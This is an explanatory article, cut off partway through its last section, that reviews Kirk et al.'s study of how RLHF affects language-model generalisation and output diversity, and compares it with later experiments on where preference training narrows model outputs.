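# Kirk et al.'s finding that RLHF improves generalisation but reduces output diversity

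## What the study compared and how it measured it

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) handle unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only to imitate example answers. But when they sampled an RLHF model many times on the same input, its outputs varied much less than those of an imitation-trained model.

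Robert Kirk, of University College London, did part of the work as an intern at Meta, and his six co-authors came from UCL, Meta and Oxford. They put the paper online in October 2023, presented it at a workshop on instruction tuning at NeurIPS 2023, and published the final version at ICLR 2024, both large machine-learning conferences. RLHF had by then become the usual way to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT and Anthropic for Claude. Developers knew that the whole procedure worked but knew much less about what each stage contributed. Earlier claims that RLHF made models repetitive rested on informal observation or simple word-overlap scores.

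### From base model to RLHF model

The procedure starts from a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Given a forum post to summarise, a base model may continue the post instead. Kirk and colleagues used LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect inputs paired with good outputs and train the model to assign a higher probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in those outputs.

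Then people compare pairs of outputs for the same input, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, which is a language model with an extra component that produces a single score for an input and an output together. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set out the method that Kirk and colleagues mostly follow. Training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the output the person preferred, r₂ is the score of the other one, and σ converts the difference into the predicted probability that the person would prefer the first output. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

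The last stage is reinforcement learning. A copy of the SFT model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the copy in small steps so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. PPO maximises this quantity for an input x and an output y:

R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(RLHF model ‖ SFT model)

RM(x, y) is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model being trained have moved from the SFT model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Kirk and colleagues used β = 0.05 for the models they trained themselves. Stiennon and colleagues compute the penalty for a single sampled output as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If training has made an output 100 times more likely than it was under the SFT model, the penalty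 at β = 0.05 is 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points of reward.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained solely to maximise its score may exploit its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Stiennon and colleagues added a KL penalty to keep outputs close to the kind on which they had trained the reward model, and to deter the model from "collapsing to a single mode", or giving one sort of answer every time. Kirk and colleagues found a loss of variety even with this penalty in place. Practice has since changed in some areas. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a later reasoning model, describes the KL penalty as mostly a hindrance to training.

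A reward model can also improve outputs without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N outputs and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Kirk and colleagues used N = 16 and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature sets how random the sampling is. At 1 the model follows its own probabilities, and lower values favour its most likely words. They included best-of-16 as a control because it uses a reward model and the SFT model, as RLHF does, but leaves the SFT model's weights unchanged. If best-of-16 and RLHF both differ from SFT in the same way, the reward model is the likely cause, but if only RLHF differs, the reinforcement learning may be the cause. The control is weaker for the finding people cite most often, because the main comparison of repeated outputs for a single input covers only RLHF and SFT.

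The study compares SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF with one another, but not with the base model. "RLHF reduces diversity" therefore means that RLHF produces less diverse outputs than SFT does. The experiments don't show whether SFT had already reduced LLaMA's diversity, or by how much.

### Two tasks, and inputs from outside them

The first task was summarising Reddit posts. Users of the site often end a long post with a short "TL;DR" summary, and Stiennon and colleagues had filtered about 3 million such posts down to 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. In one of them a nervous 20-year-old describes a first date, a bicycle ride to the beach, and asks for tips. Stiennon and colleagues had also paid people to compare summaries, and released 64,832 comparisons. Kirk and colleagues trained their own SFT, reward and RLHF models on this material. (They put the comparisons at about 64,000, though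 an appendix lists 92,858 for reward-model training alone.)

Kirk and colleagues tested in-distribution performance on held-out Reddit posts, the kind of input the models had trained on. For the out-of-distribution test, they used CNN and Daily Mail news articles, which come with reference summaries and were unlike anything in the fine-tuning data.

To save computing power, Kirk et al. froze the first 80% of the network's layers and fine-tuned only the rest. They tested the effect on quality with three small models and found that freezing lowered it about as much as moving down one model size. They did not test how freezing affects diversity.

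Kirk et al. also repeated the summarisation experiments with OPT, an older family of base models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The unfamiliar inputs were still Reddit posts, which is a smaller shift than going from Reddit to newspapers. In one version, the models were trained on posts shorter than the median of 245 words and tested on longer ones. A second version split the posts by sentiment, and a third trained on the forum r/relationships and tested on all the others. A separate reward model, trained on the full dataset, scored the results, and best-of-N used 64 samples instead of 16.

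For the second task, instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing models instead of training their own. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had released these models with *AlpacaFarm*, a toolkit for studying training on human feedback. These too start from LLaMA 7B. Dubois and colleagues trained the SFT model on 10,000 instructions with answers by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and the reward model on human comparisons of answers to another 10,000 instructions. They found that PPO more than doubled the average output length, and that both their crowdworkers and their simulated judges preferred longer answers. Both findings complicate any comparison of SFT with RLHF on this task.

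Kirk and colleagues tested these models on three sets of instructions:

- new ones generated in the same way as the training set, as the in-distribution test;
- AlpacaEval, 805 instructions that Dubois and colleagues had assembled from five public collections, with requests such as discussing the causes of the Great Depression;
- Sequential Instructions, a harder set that Kirk and colleagues generated with text-davinci-003, in which each request has several linked steps. One calls for a history of the Cold War, then its outcome, then its significance today.

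### Scoring performance

GPT-4 judged the outputs because human evaluation is slow and expensive. For summaries, it was given the post and two candidates, told that a good summary is precise and concise, and asked to rank them as most humans would. One candidate came from the model under test, and the other was a reference answer, written by a person for summaries and by text-davinci-003 for instructions. A model's win rate is the percentage of comparisons it won. On instructions, a 50% win rate means that the model did as well as text-davinci-003, whose answers the SFT model had been trained to copy.

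Kirk and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could stand in for human judges. On the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, it picked the same summary as the person 71.7% of the time for Reddit posts and 65.5% for news, about as often as people agreed with one another (70% and 66%). Two people then labelled outputs from the study's own models, for 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. Agreement on individual items ranged from 69% to 74%, and Kirk and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a good proxy.

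In that second check, which used 25 news articles, GPT-4 gave the RLHF model a win rate of 24% and the SFT model 8%, while the human labellers gave both models 30%. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but it is the only one in which people judged out-of-distribution summaries, and their ratings did not show the advantage for RLHF that GPT-4's did.

Kirk and colleagues used the win rates to compute a generalisation gap, which is in-distribution performance minus out-of-distribution performance. A model with a smaller gap drops less on unfamiliar inputs but is not necessarily better. For example, a model that wins 35% of comparisons on familiar inputs and 30% on unfamiliar ones has a gap of 5 points, while one that wins 60% and 45% has a gap of 15 points but is better on both kinds of input. They also had GPT-4 compare two models' outputs directly and checked whether the winner's margin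 grew on unfamiliar inputs.

### Scoring diversity

To measure diversity, Kirk et al. sampled 16 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs from the test set. They then applied three metrics, each of which takes a set of texts and returns one number.

The traditional measure of diversity in word sequences divides the number of distinct words, or distinct runs of several words (n-grams), by the total number. Longer texts repeat more words, so they score lower simply because they are longer. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) proposed an expectation-adjusted version, EAD, which divides instead by the number of distinct items expected in a random text of the same length. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this expected number as V[1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C], for a vocabulary of V words and a text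 of C words. With V = 1,000, a text of 100 words should contain about 95 distinct words, and a text of 1,000 words about 632. A 100-word text with 60 distinct words and a 1,000-word text with 400 score 0.60 and 0.40 on the old measure, but both score 0.63 on EAD. The correction assumes that every word is equally likely, which is not true of real language, and Kirk and colleagues warn that most diversity scores still depend on length. They averaged EAD over runs of one to five words.

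The study measured diversity of meaning with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of outputs. If three outputs have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the average is 0.867 and the score is 1 − 0.867 = 0.133. With sixteen outputs, the average covers 120 pairs.

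A natural language inference (NLI) model predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) uses these predictions to compute a diversity score that rises with contradictions and falls with entailments. The score makes sense for conversation, where "yes" and "no" may both be good replies, but it fits summaries badly. Two faithful summaries of the same post should not contradict each other, so a high score could reflect mistakes as easily as variety.

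Kirk and colleagues cite Tevet and Berant (2020), *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, in support of all three scores, but that paper tested only two of them, since the NLI score did not exist yet. Tevet and Berant had people write sets of five responses that either differed in content or expressed one idea in five ways, and tested which measures could tell the two kinds of set apart. Distinct n-grams did so 67% to 77% of the time depending on the task, compared with 79% to 90% for Sentence-BERT and 81% to 95% for human raters. Tevet and Berant also deliberately excluded summarisation, the task from which Kirk and colleagues drew their diversity results, because variety is not necessarily desirable in summaries.

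Each score can be applied in two ways. Per-input diversity is the score of the 16 outputs for one input, averaged over the 500 inputs. Across-input diversity takes a single output from each input and scores the 500 together. The two can come apart, as these invented summaries show:

| | Outputs for the beach-date post | Outputs for a post about a landlord | Per-input diversity | Across-input diversity |
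|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | "First date at the beach, what should I bring?" "First beach date, what should I bring?" "First date at the beach, what do I bring?" | "Landlord kept my deposit, can I sue?" "My landlord kept my deposit, can I sue?" "Landlord kept the deposit, could I sue?" | Low | High |
| Model B | "Feeling lost, need advice." "Am I overreacting here?" "Long story, what would you do?" | "Am I overreacting here?" "Long story, what would you do?" "Feeling lost, need advice." | Moderate | No higher than per-input |

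Model A gives the same summary every time it sees a particular post, while model B reuses a few lines whatever the post is about. Model A's repetition would be obvious to someone who wants several drafts to choose from, but not to someone who needs only one summary per post. Across-input scores, which compare outputs for different posts, also tend to be high for any competent model because 500 different posts need 500 different summaries. This leaves less room for two models' scores to differ.

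## What it found about generalisation and diversity

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF outperformed SFT on every LLaMA test set, with both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. But performance usually dropped about as much for RLHF as for SFT when the inputs became unfamiliar, and this drop, the generalisation gap, was clearly smaller for RLHF on only one test.

### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

| Unfamiliar inputs | Win rate, best to worst | Generalisation gap |
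|---|---|---|
| News articles, after training on Reddit posts | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

Within each task, the three methods finished in the same order on familiar inputs.

Kirk and colleagues write in their abstract that RLHF generalises better than SFT, "particularly as the distribution shift between train and test becomes larger". The evidence for the claim about larger shifts is the contrast between the two instruction test sets. Going from Reddit posts to newspaper articles is also a big shift, which they call difficult, but RLHF only kept its existing lead there. They did not measure how far each test set is from the training data. They treat AlpacaEval as the easier set, although it came from outside collections, and Sequential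 Instructions as the harder one, although they generated it with an adjusted version of the method used for the training set.

Direct comparisons between models were slightly more favourable to RLHF. Its win rate against SFT was about 3.5% higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions, and best-of-16's rose by about the same amount. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as better generalisation that the gap did not capture. In their conclusion, however, they write that on the easier shifts RLHF generalised "similarly or slightly worse than SFT" by both measures, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.5% gain. They call the results "mixed" once performance on familiar inputs is taken into account, which seems right. The slides for their conference talk, *Understanding the Effects RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, omit this qualification and present these results under the heading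 "RLHF is better than SFT".

The judges' preference for long answers may explain part of RLHF's lead in instruction following. A longer answer is more likely to look complete when a request has several steps, so length could also explain part of the Sequential Instructions result. The experiments did not control for length.

The small human check is a reason to be careful about how much each model's win rate dropped from Reddit posts to news articles. On news articles, GPT-4 favoured RLHF but people did not. On 25 Reddit posts, GPT-4 gave both models a win rate of 40%, while people gave RLHF 48% and SFT 40%. SFT therefore dropped more than RLHF in GPT-4's judgement (32 points against 16), but RLHF dropped more in the human judgement (18 points against 10). The samples are too small to settle which is right, since GPT-4's win rates on news amount to six articles for RLHF and two for SFT.

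### What best-of-16 adds

Best-of-16 did better than RLHF at summarisation, which surprised Kirk and colleagues, though they note an earlier case of the same result. Its generalisation gap was the same as SFT's, which they attribute to the reward model. The reward model picked the summary that people preferred 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles. People also agree with one another about four points less often on news, so this drop may not mean that the reward model got worse. If both the reward model and the SFT model had become worse on news, the two losses should have compounded and given best-of-16 a bigger gap than SFT. More likely, the reward model still chose well among the sixteen candidates, but the candidates were worse.

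RLHF outperformed best-of-16 on instruction following, the reverse of the summarisation result. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why. Both the tasks and the training procedures differed.

The OPT models partly replicated the summarisation results. At 6.7 billion parameters, best-of-64 scored highest, followed by RLHF and then SFT, on familiar posts and on all three kinds of unfamiliar ones. At intermediate sizes, RLHF scored higher than best-of-64. The smallest reward models could not distinguish good summaries from bad. In a side experiment on freezing layers, reward models with 125 million and 350 million parameters agreed with people 48.2% and 49.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Consistent with this, best-of-64 improved on SFT only above 350 million parameters.

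Kirk and colleagues did not test why RLHF generalises better, but they mention two possible explanations in an appendix. The first comes from research on imitation learning outside language, where methods that also train a system on situations missing from the examples often generalise better than methods that only copy the examples. The second is a hypothesis by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg that SFT may train a model to produce statements that contradict its internal knowledge, while RLHF does not force it to.

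### Sixteen summaries of the same post

The drop in per-input diversity was much larger than any difference in generalisation. The paper gives LLaMA's scores only as charts, which show RLHF far below SFT on EAD (variety of word sequences) and Sentence-BERT (variety of meaning). The NLI score, which counts contradictions and entailments, shows no meaningful difference.

Kirk and colleagues give exact figures for OPT, averaged over the three ways of splitting the Reddit data. These are the smallest and largest of the five sizes:

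| Diversity score | 125M, RLHF | 125M, SFT | 6.7B, RLHF | 6.7B, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per input: EAD | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Per input: Sentence-BERT | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Per input: NLI | −1.08 | 0.26 | −1.54 | 0.06 |
| Across inputs: EAD | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across inputs: Sentence-BERT | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Across inputs: NLI | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

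An EAD of 0.07 is close to the lowest score possible here. A model that wrote the same summary sixteen times would score roughly 0.06, because only about one in sixteen of its word sequences would be distinct. So after RLHF, the largest OPT model wrote nearly the same summary every time, even at temperature 1. The Sentence-BERT score of 0.06 also indicates this, because it means that two summaries of the same post had an average similarity of 0.94, compared with 0.55 for the SFT model. For summaries of different posts, the average similarity was 0.27 under both methods.

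LLaMA's output diversity did not fall that far. The EAD axis on its chart starts at 0.2, well above OPT's 0.07, so the OPT figures should not be used in place of the main result. They also may not show a trend with model size. RLHF's EAD stayed between 0.13 and 0.16 in the four smaller OPT models, then halved at 6.7 billion parameters. SFT's EAD was around 0.8 at every size.

The two families also differ in their per-input NLI scores, which fell heavily under RLHF for OPT at every size but did not change for LLaMA. OPT's drop adds little information beyond the other two scores, since near-identical summaries entail one another and entailment lowers the NLI score. But it means the main text's statement that all models are "similarly diverse" in a logical sense holds only for LLaMA.

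Some of the variety in SFT's outputs that RLHF removed may also have been mistakes. At temperature 1, a model sometimes picks unlikely words, and a summary that misrepresents the post raises both the EAD and Sentence-BERT diversity scores just as a good alternative summary does. Kirk and colleagues did not filter the sixteen outputs for quality before scoring them.

Per-input diversity fell about as sharply in the 125-million and 350-million-parameter OPT models as in the larger ones, even though the reward models at those sizes predicted people's preferences no better than chance. In these cases, at least, the loss of diversity can't have come from the model learning which summaries people like.

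### Summaries of different posts

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus suggested, in a post on the forum LessWrong, that RLHF causes mode collapse, in which a model drifts towards the same kind of text even when the prompts differ. Kirk and colleagues believe their work is "the first rigorous empirical demonstration" that RLHF specifically causes this across-input mode collapse.

Their main evidence is LLaMA's across-input scores. RLHF scores slightly lower than SFT on EAD and Sentence-BERT and no different on NLI. Best-of-16 scores about the same as SFT or higher on the first two, so the reward model alone can't explain the drop. The differences are so small that Kirk et al. cut off the bottom of every axis to make them visible, as the caption acknowledges. The error bars show how much the score varies with the choice of output for each post, but not how much it would vary if someone retrained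 the models.

The OPT results are weaker evidence that RLHF reduces diversity than the paper's text suggests. Kirk and colleagues write that RLHF models are "consistently less diverse" on across-input Sentence-BERT. The difference was 0.10 at 125 million parameters, then 0.02, 0.05 and 0.04 at the next three sizes, and zero at 6.7 billion. On EAD, the difference was large only in the smallest model. On NLI, it was large at first but had closed by 2.7 billion parameters, where RLHF scored marginally higher. At the largest size, the scores with and without RLHF are equal to two decimal places on all three metrics.

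The best-of-N control result doesn't hold in the largest OPT model either. Best-of-64 scored 0.86, 0.71 and 0.30 on the three measures, a little lower than both RLHF and SFT.

The clearest across-input collapse in the study therefore occurred in a 125-million-parameter model trained with a reward model that was less accurate than chance. This shows that reinforcement learning can push a small model into stock phrases, but it is weak evidence about RLHF as developers use it. The largest OPT model is better evidence. It wrote almost the same summary each time it saw a given post, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's.

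Another problem is that Sentence-BERT scores depend mostly on what a text is about, so a model could give every summary the same tone and structure and still score as diverse. In the October 2023 version, Kirk and colleagues concluded that RLHF models tend to produce text "of a specific style regardless of the input". The final version says "more similar text" instead, which is closer to what they measured. It would be fair to call the result the first measurement of a small drop in across-input diversity in one 7-billion-parameter model, but calling it a demonstration of mode collapse is too strong.

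### Two results that complicate the picture

All of these diversity figures come from summarisation. Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on the instruction-following models but "did not see any meaningful differences" between them. They published no numbers for these tests and focused on summarisation because it had "the most compelling results".

Kirk et al. suspect the diversity scores are unreliable here because the measures suit short texts, perhaps a single sentence, and answers to instructions are much longer, especially RLHF's. This is plausible, but extra length ought to lower RLHF's n-gram score, which would exaggerate a drop in diversity rather than hide one. The measures may instead not be sensitive enough for long answers, or these particular models may not have lost much diversity. A later study of the same training stages, *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning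 of Large Language Models*, found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect variety in word-by-word predictions and variety in finished outputs differently, so the choice of measure matters.

The null result for instruction following deserves more attention than it gets, because following instructions is much closer to what people do with a chatbot than summarising Reddit posts is. Kirk and colleagues found the loss of diversity in summarisation, but they write in a note on broader impact that diversity matters more for a chatbot than for a summarisation system.

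The KL penalty ties the RLHF model to the more diverse SFT model, so a heavier penalty should preserve more diversity but reduce reward. To test whether the penalty's weight, β, could trade reward against diversity, Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA summarisation models with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Raising β generally made the summaries worse, as they expected, but it also lowered per-input diversity.

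Kirk et al. don't explain why diversity fell as the KL penalty rose, which is odd. With a large enough penalty, the optimal policy is the SFT model itself, with all its diversity, so the trend must reverse at some point if training works properly. Perhaps training went wrong at the higher settings, or diversity only recovers with a coefficient above 1.0. The experiment shows that raising the penalty was not an easy way to restore diversity in this setup, but it doesn't show that a KL penalty reduces diversity in general.

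### A trade-off, for now

Kirk and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between generalisation and diversity. Whether the data support this depends on what "generalisation" means. If it means doing well on unfamiliar inputs, the summarisation results show the trade-off, because RLHF models summarised news articles better than SFT models did, but their repeated summaries of the same text varied much less. If it means a smaller drop in performance when the inputs change, no single task shows the trade-off. In summarisation, RLHF reduced diversity, but its drop in performance was no smaller than SFT's. On Sequential Instructions, RLHF had the smaller drop, but the initial tests had found no loss of diversity. A trade-off between quality and diversity would describe the evidence better.

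Kirk et al. therefore recommend RLHF where a model will meet inputs far from its training data, as a public chatbot does. They suggest that SFT may be preferable where varied outputs are needed, as in writing stories, red-teaming (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave) and rejection sampling (generating many candidates and keeping only the good ones). The last example is a little awkward, since best-of-N is itself rejection sampling, but it makes sense because generating many candidates helps only if they differ.

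Best-of-N suits cases where the reward model will stay accurate on new inputs. Recognising toxic text is probably easier than never writing any, for instance, so a filter may generalise better than a retrained model. With N = 16, the method requires sixteen generations and sixteen reward-model scores for every answer a user sees, and that answer can be no better than the SFT model's best candidate.

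Kirk and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off is inherent in RLHF or results from how people currently do it, though they suspect both contribute. They expect that methods eventually reach a limit where they can't gain diversity without losing performance, but that present methods haven't reached it. If so, it should be possible to make SFT models better or RLHF models more varied. They point to older reinforcement-learning methods that reward a system for finding several different solutions to a problem.

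## Why preference training narrows output, and what later experiments show

RLHF's training objective has a mathematically best solution, and when the KL penalty is weak, that solution puts most of its probability on very few answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy (a model's probabilities for its possible outputs) is:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_ref is the reference model, which in RLHF is the SFT model, r is the reward model's score, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Dividing each result by the total for all answers turns it into a probability. Take an invented prompt with three possible answers:

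| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at β = 0.05 | Best policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.0 | 92.5% | 64.7% |
| B | 30% | 0.9 | 7.5% | 31.8% |
| C | 20% | 0 | Almost 0% | 3.5% |

A's reward is only 0.1 higher than B's, but at β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, that difference multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 7.4. At β = 0.5, it multiplies the ratio by only 1.2. If the rewards were equal, the ratio would stay at 5 to 3 for any value of β. With no KL penalty, the best policy would give A every time, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls distribution collapse.

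GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude from this formula that successful training should often reduce diversity (*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, 2025, later published at ICLR 2026). At β = 0.001, which they call a common setting, an answer with a reward 0.1 higher than that of an otherwise equally likely answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

They also trained a small model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Under the formula, the model would have kept its starting ratio of 1s to 2s, so actual training can narrow output further than the formula requires.

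Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason. During training, an answer's update depends on its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose answers A, B and C had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward would be 0.8, so A's update would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A would gain more than B only because it was already more common, and that gain would make its next update larger still. This analysis leaves out the KL penalty, which works against the effect.

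### Why a stronger penalty might not help

The formula predicts that diversity will eventually rise with β, whereas Kirk and colleagues saw it fall. One possible reason is that PPO, which relies on noisy estimates of rewards and penalties from sampled outputs, did not get close to the best policy. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, avoided sampling by using multiple-choice questions, for which they could calculate the reward and penalty exactly. They trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, then told them to answer from the other side. A weaker penalty made the models worse at this, as the formula would suggest. This supports the formula only indirectly, because they measured how well models followed instructions to change sides, not how much repeated outputs varied.

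Diversity can also fall as β rises over part of its range, even if training works perfectly. Suppose the SFT model gives a mediocre answer 90% of the time and a better one, with a reward 0.5 higher, 10% of the time. The best policy gives almost only the better answer at β = 0.05, each answer half the time at about 0.23, and the mediocre one 85% of the time at 1.0. Rerunning Kirk and colleagues' experiment with higher values of β could help show which explanation is right.

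### Annotators prefer familiar text

The rewards may also favour common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people judging outputs have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. The paper models the reward as true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of the answer's probability under a base model. With this reward, the best policy raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, and three equally useful answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% move to 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

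To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses. Both answers in a pair addressed the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but some of the effect may not be bias, because the clearer of two equally correct answers may also be the more predictable one.

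If Zhang and colleagues are right, a better reward model wouldn't prevent the loss of diversity, because it would learn the annotators' preference for familiar text more accurately. But typicality bias can't be the only cause, since Kirk and colleagues' smallest OPT models lost diversity even with reward models no better than chance. The formula concentrates probability on the highest-scoring outputs even when people don't prefer them.

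### Which training stage causes the loss

The formula starts from the SFT model, so, like Kirk and colleagues' comparison, it leaves out any diversity the model lost during SFT. O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure diversity stage by stage, using a series of models trained under controlled conditions. (The research group EleutherAI lists the paper on its website with "Model Collapse" instead of "Mode Collapse" in the title.) Researchers later attributed the loss of diversity to different stages: the reward-based step in creative tasks, SFT in reasoning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) in story writing. DPO trains a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but aims at the same best policy as RLHF.

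Karouzos, Tan and Aletras made the most detailed comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. Each version had 7 billion parameters. The 15 tasks included summarisation, mathematics, coding and story writing. For each prompt, they sampled 16 outputs at a temperature of 0.6 and used Sentence-BERT to measure how much the outputs differed in meaning.

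The table gives the diversity remaining after each stage as a percentage of the base model's. The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked a larger model, Tulu 3, to continue poems. The final column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the SFT model's diversity DPO removed.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Share of SFT diversity lost at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
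| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% | 11% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% | 37% |
| Olmo 3, RL only | – | – | 93% | – |
| Tulu 3 70B, poems | 46% | 24% | – | 48% |

Think, the version that reasons before answering, lost 62 points at SFT and 4 at DPO, then regained 4 at RL. Instruct, which answers directly, lost 38 points at SFT, 23 at DPO and 5 at RL. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Two other models generated all of Think's 2.3 million SFT examples, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

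Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, and it recovered a median of 40% of the diversity Think had lost. This suggests that more varied examples can restore some lost diversity. But retraining a narrowed model may have effects of its own, so the comparison isn't a clean test of broad against narrow data.

These results qualify Kirk and colleagues' finding but don't refute it. SFT caused the largest loss of diversity when measured from the base model, in all three lines that included it. But preference training still reduced diversity every time, by between a tenth and a half, when measured from the SFT model, as Kirk and colleagues did. In Instruct, DPO had its largest effects on reasoning about code and on summarisation, the task where Kirk and colleagues found their drop.

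The 93% for models given only RL doesn't show that RLHF is harmless. That training used automatically checkable rewards, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct, with no KL penalty and no reward model trained on human preferences. It also changed the models fairly little, and a model that training barely changes will keep most of its diversity. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these models answered 50% to 61% correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Checkable rewards can also narrow output. On the same problems, Instruct's RL stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity.

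### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all outputs with the diversity of correct ones alone. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise formatting instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained when they counted only correct outputs. In mathematics the figure was 57% to 64%. On two coding tests it was 38% and less than 10%, so most of the loss on those tests came from removing errors.

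Narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most frequent, a common way to improve accuracy. With 16 samples on GSM8K, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already much more accurate, and its answers were too similar for extra samples to help much.

The split can't be calculated for summaries or stories, which have no single correct answer. In story writing, an AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Think told similar stories in more varied words. Its word-sequence score, EAD, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its Sentence-BERT score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In Kirk and colleagues' summaries, both scores fell, so their finding about wording doesn't carry over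 to every task.

Output can also be too diverse. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with the people they were meant to imitate. They calculated how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. For example, if people split evenly between two answers, two people's answers match 50% of the time. A model that splits 80–20 matches 68% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.36.

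Before fine-tuning on survey answers, three of four instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers measured similarity between solutions instead of exact matches, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on enough human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the difference between the two matching rates can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. SFT that closely reproduces its training data must therefore reproduce how varied that data is, whether it consists of diverse human responses or the narrow output of two similar models. The researchers did not test preference training, which aims for high reward instead of matching the training data.

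### Later tests of generalisation

In an earlier paper, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated Kirk and colleagues' move from Reddit posts to news articles with newer models. They compared SFT with five ways of training on preferences, including PPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each output against others for the same prompt. GPT-5-nano judged the summaries against human-written ones. These are the win rates for models trained only on Reddit data:

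| Model and method | Reddit posts | News articles | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B, SFT | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B, GRPO | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 |

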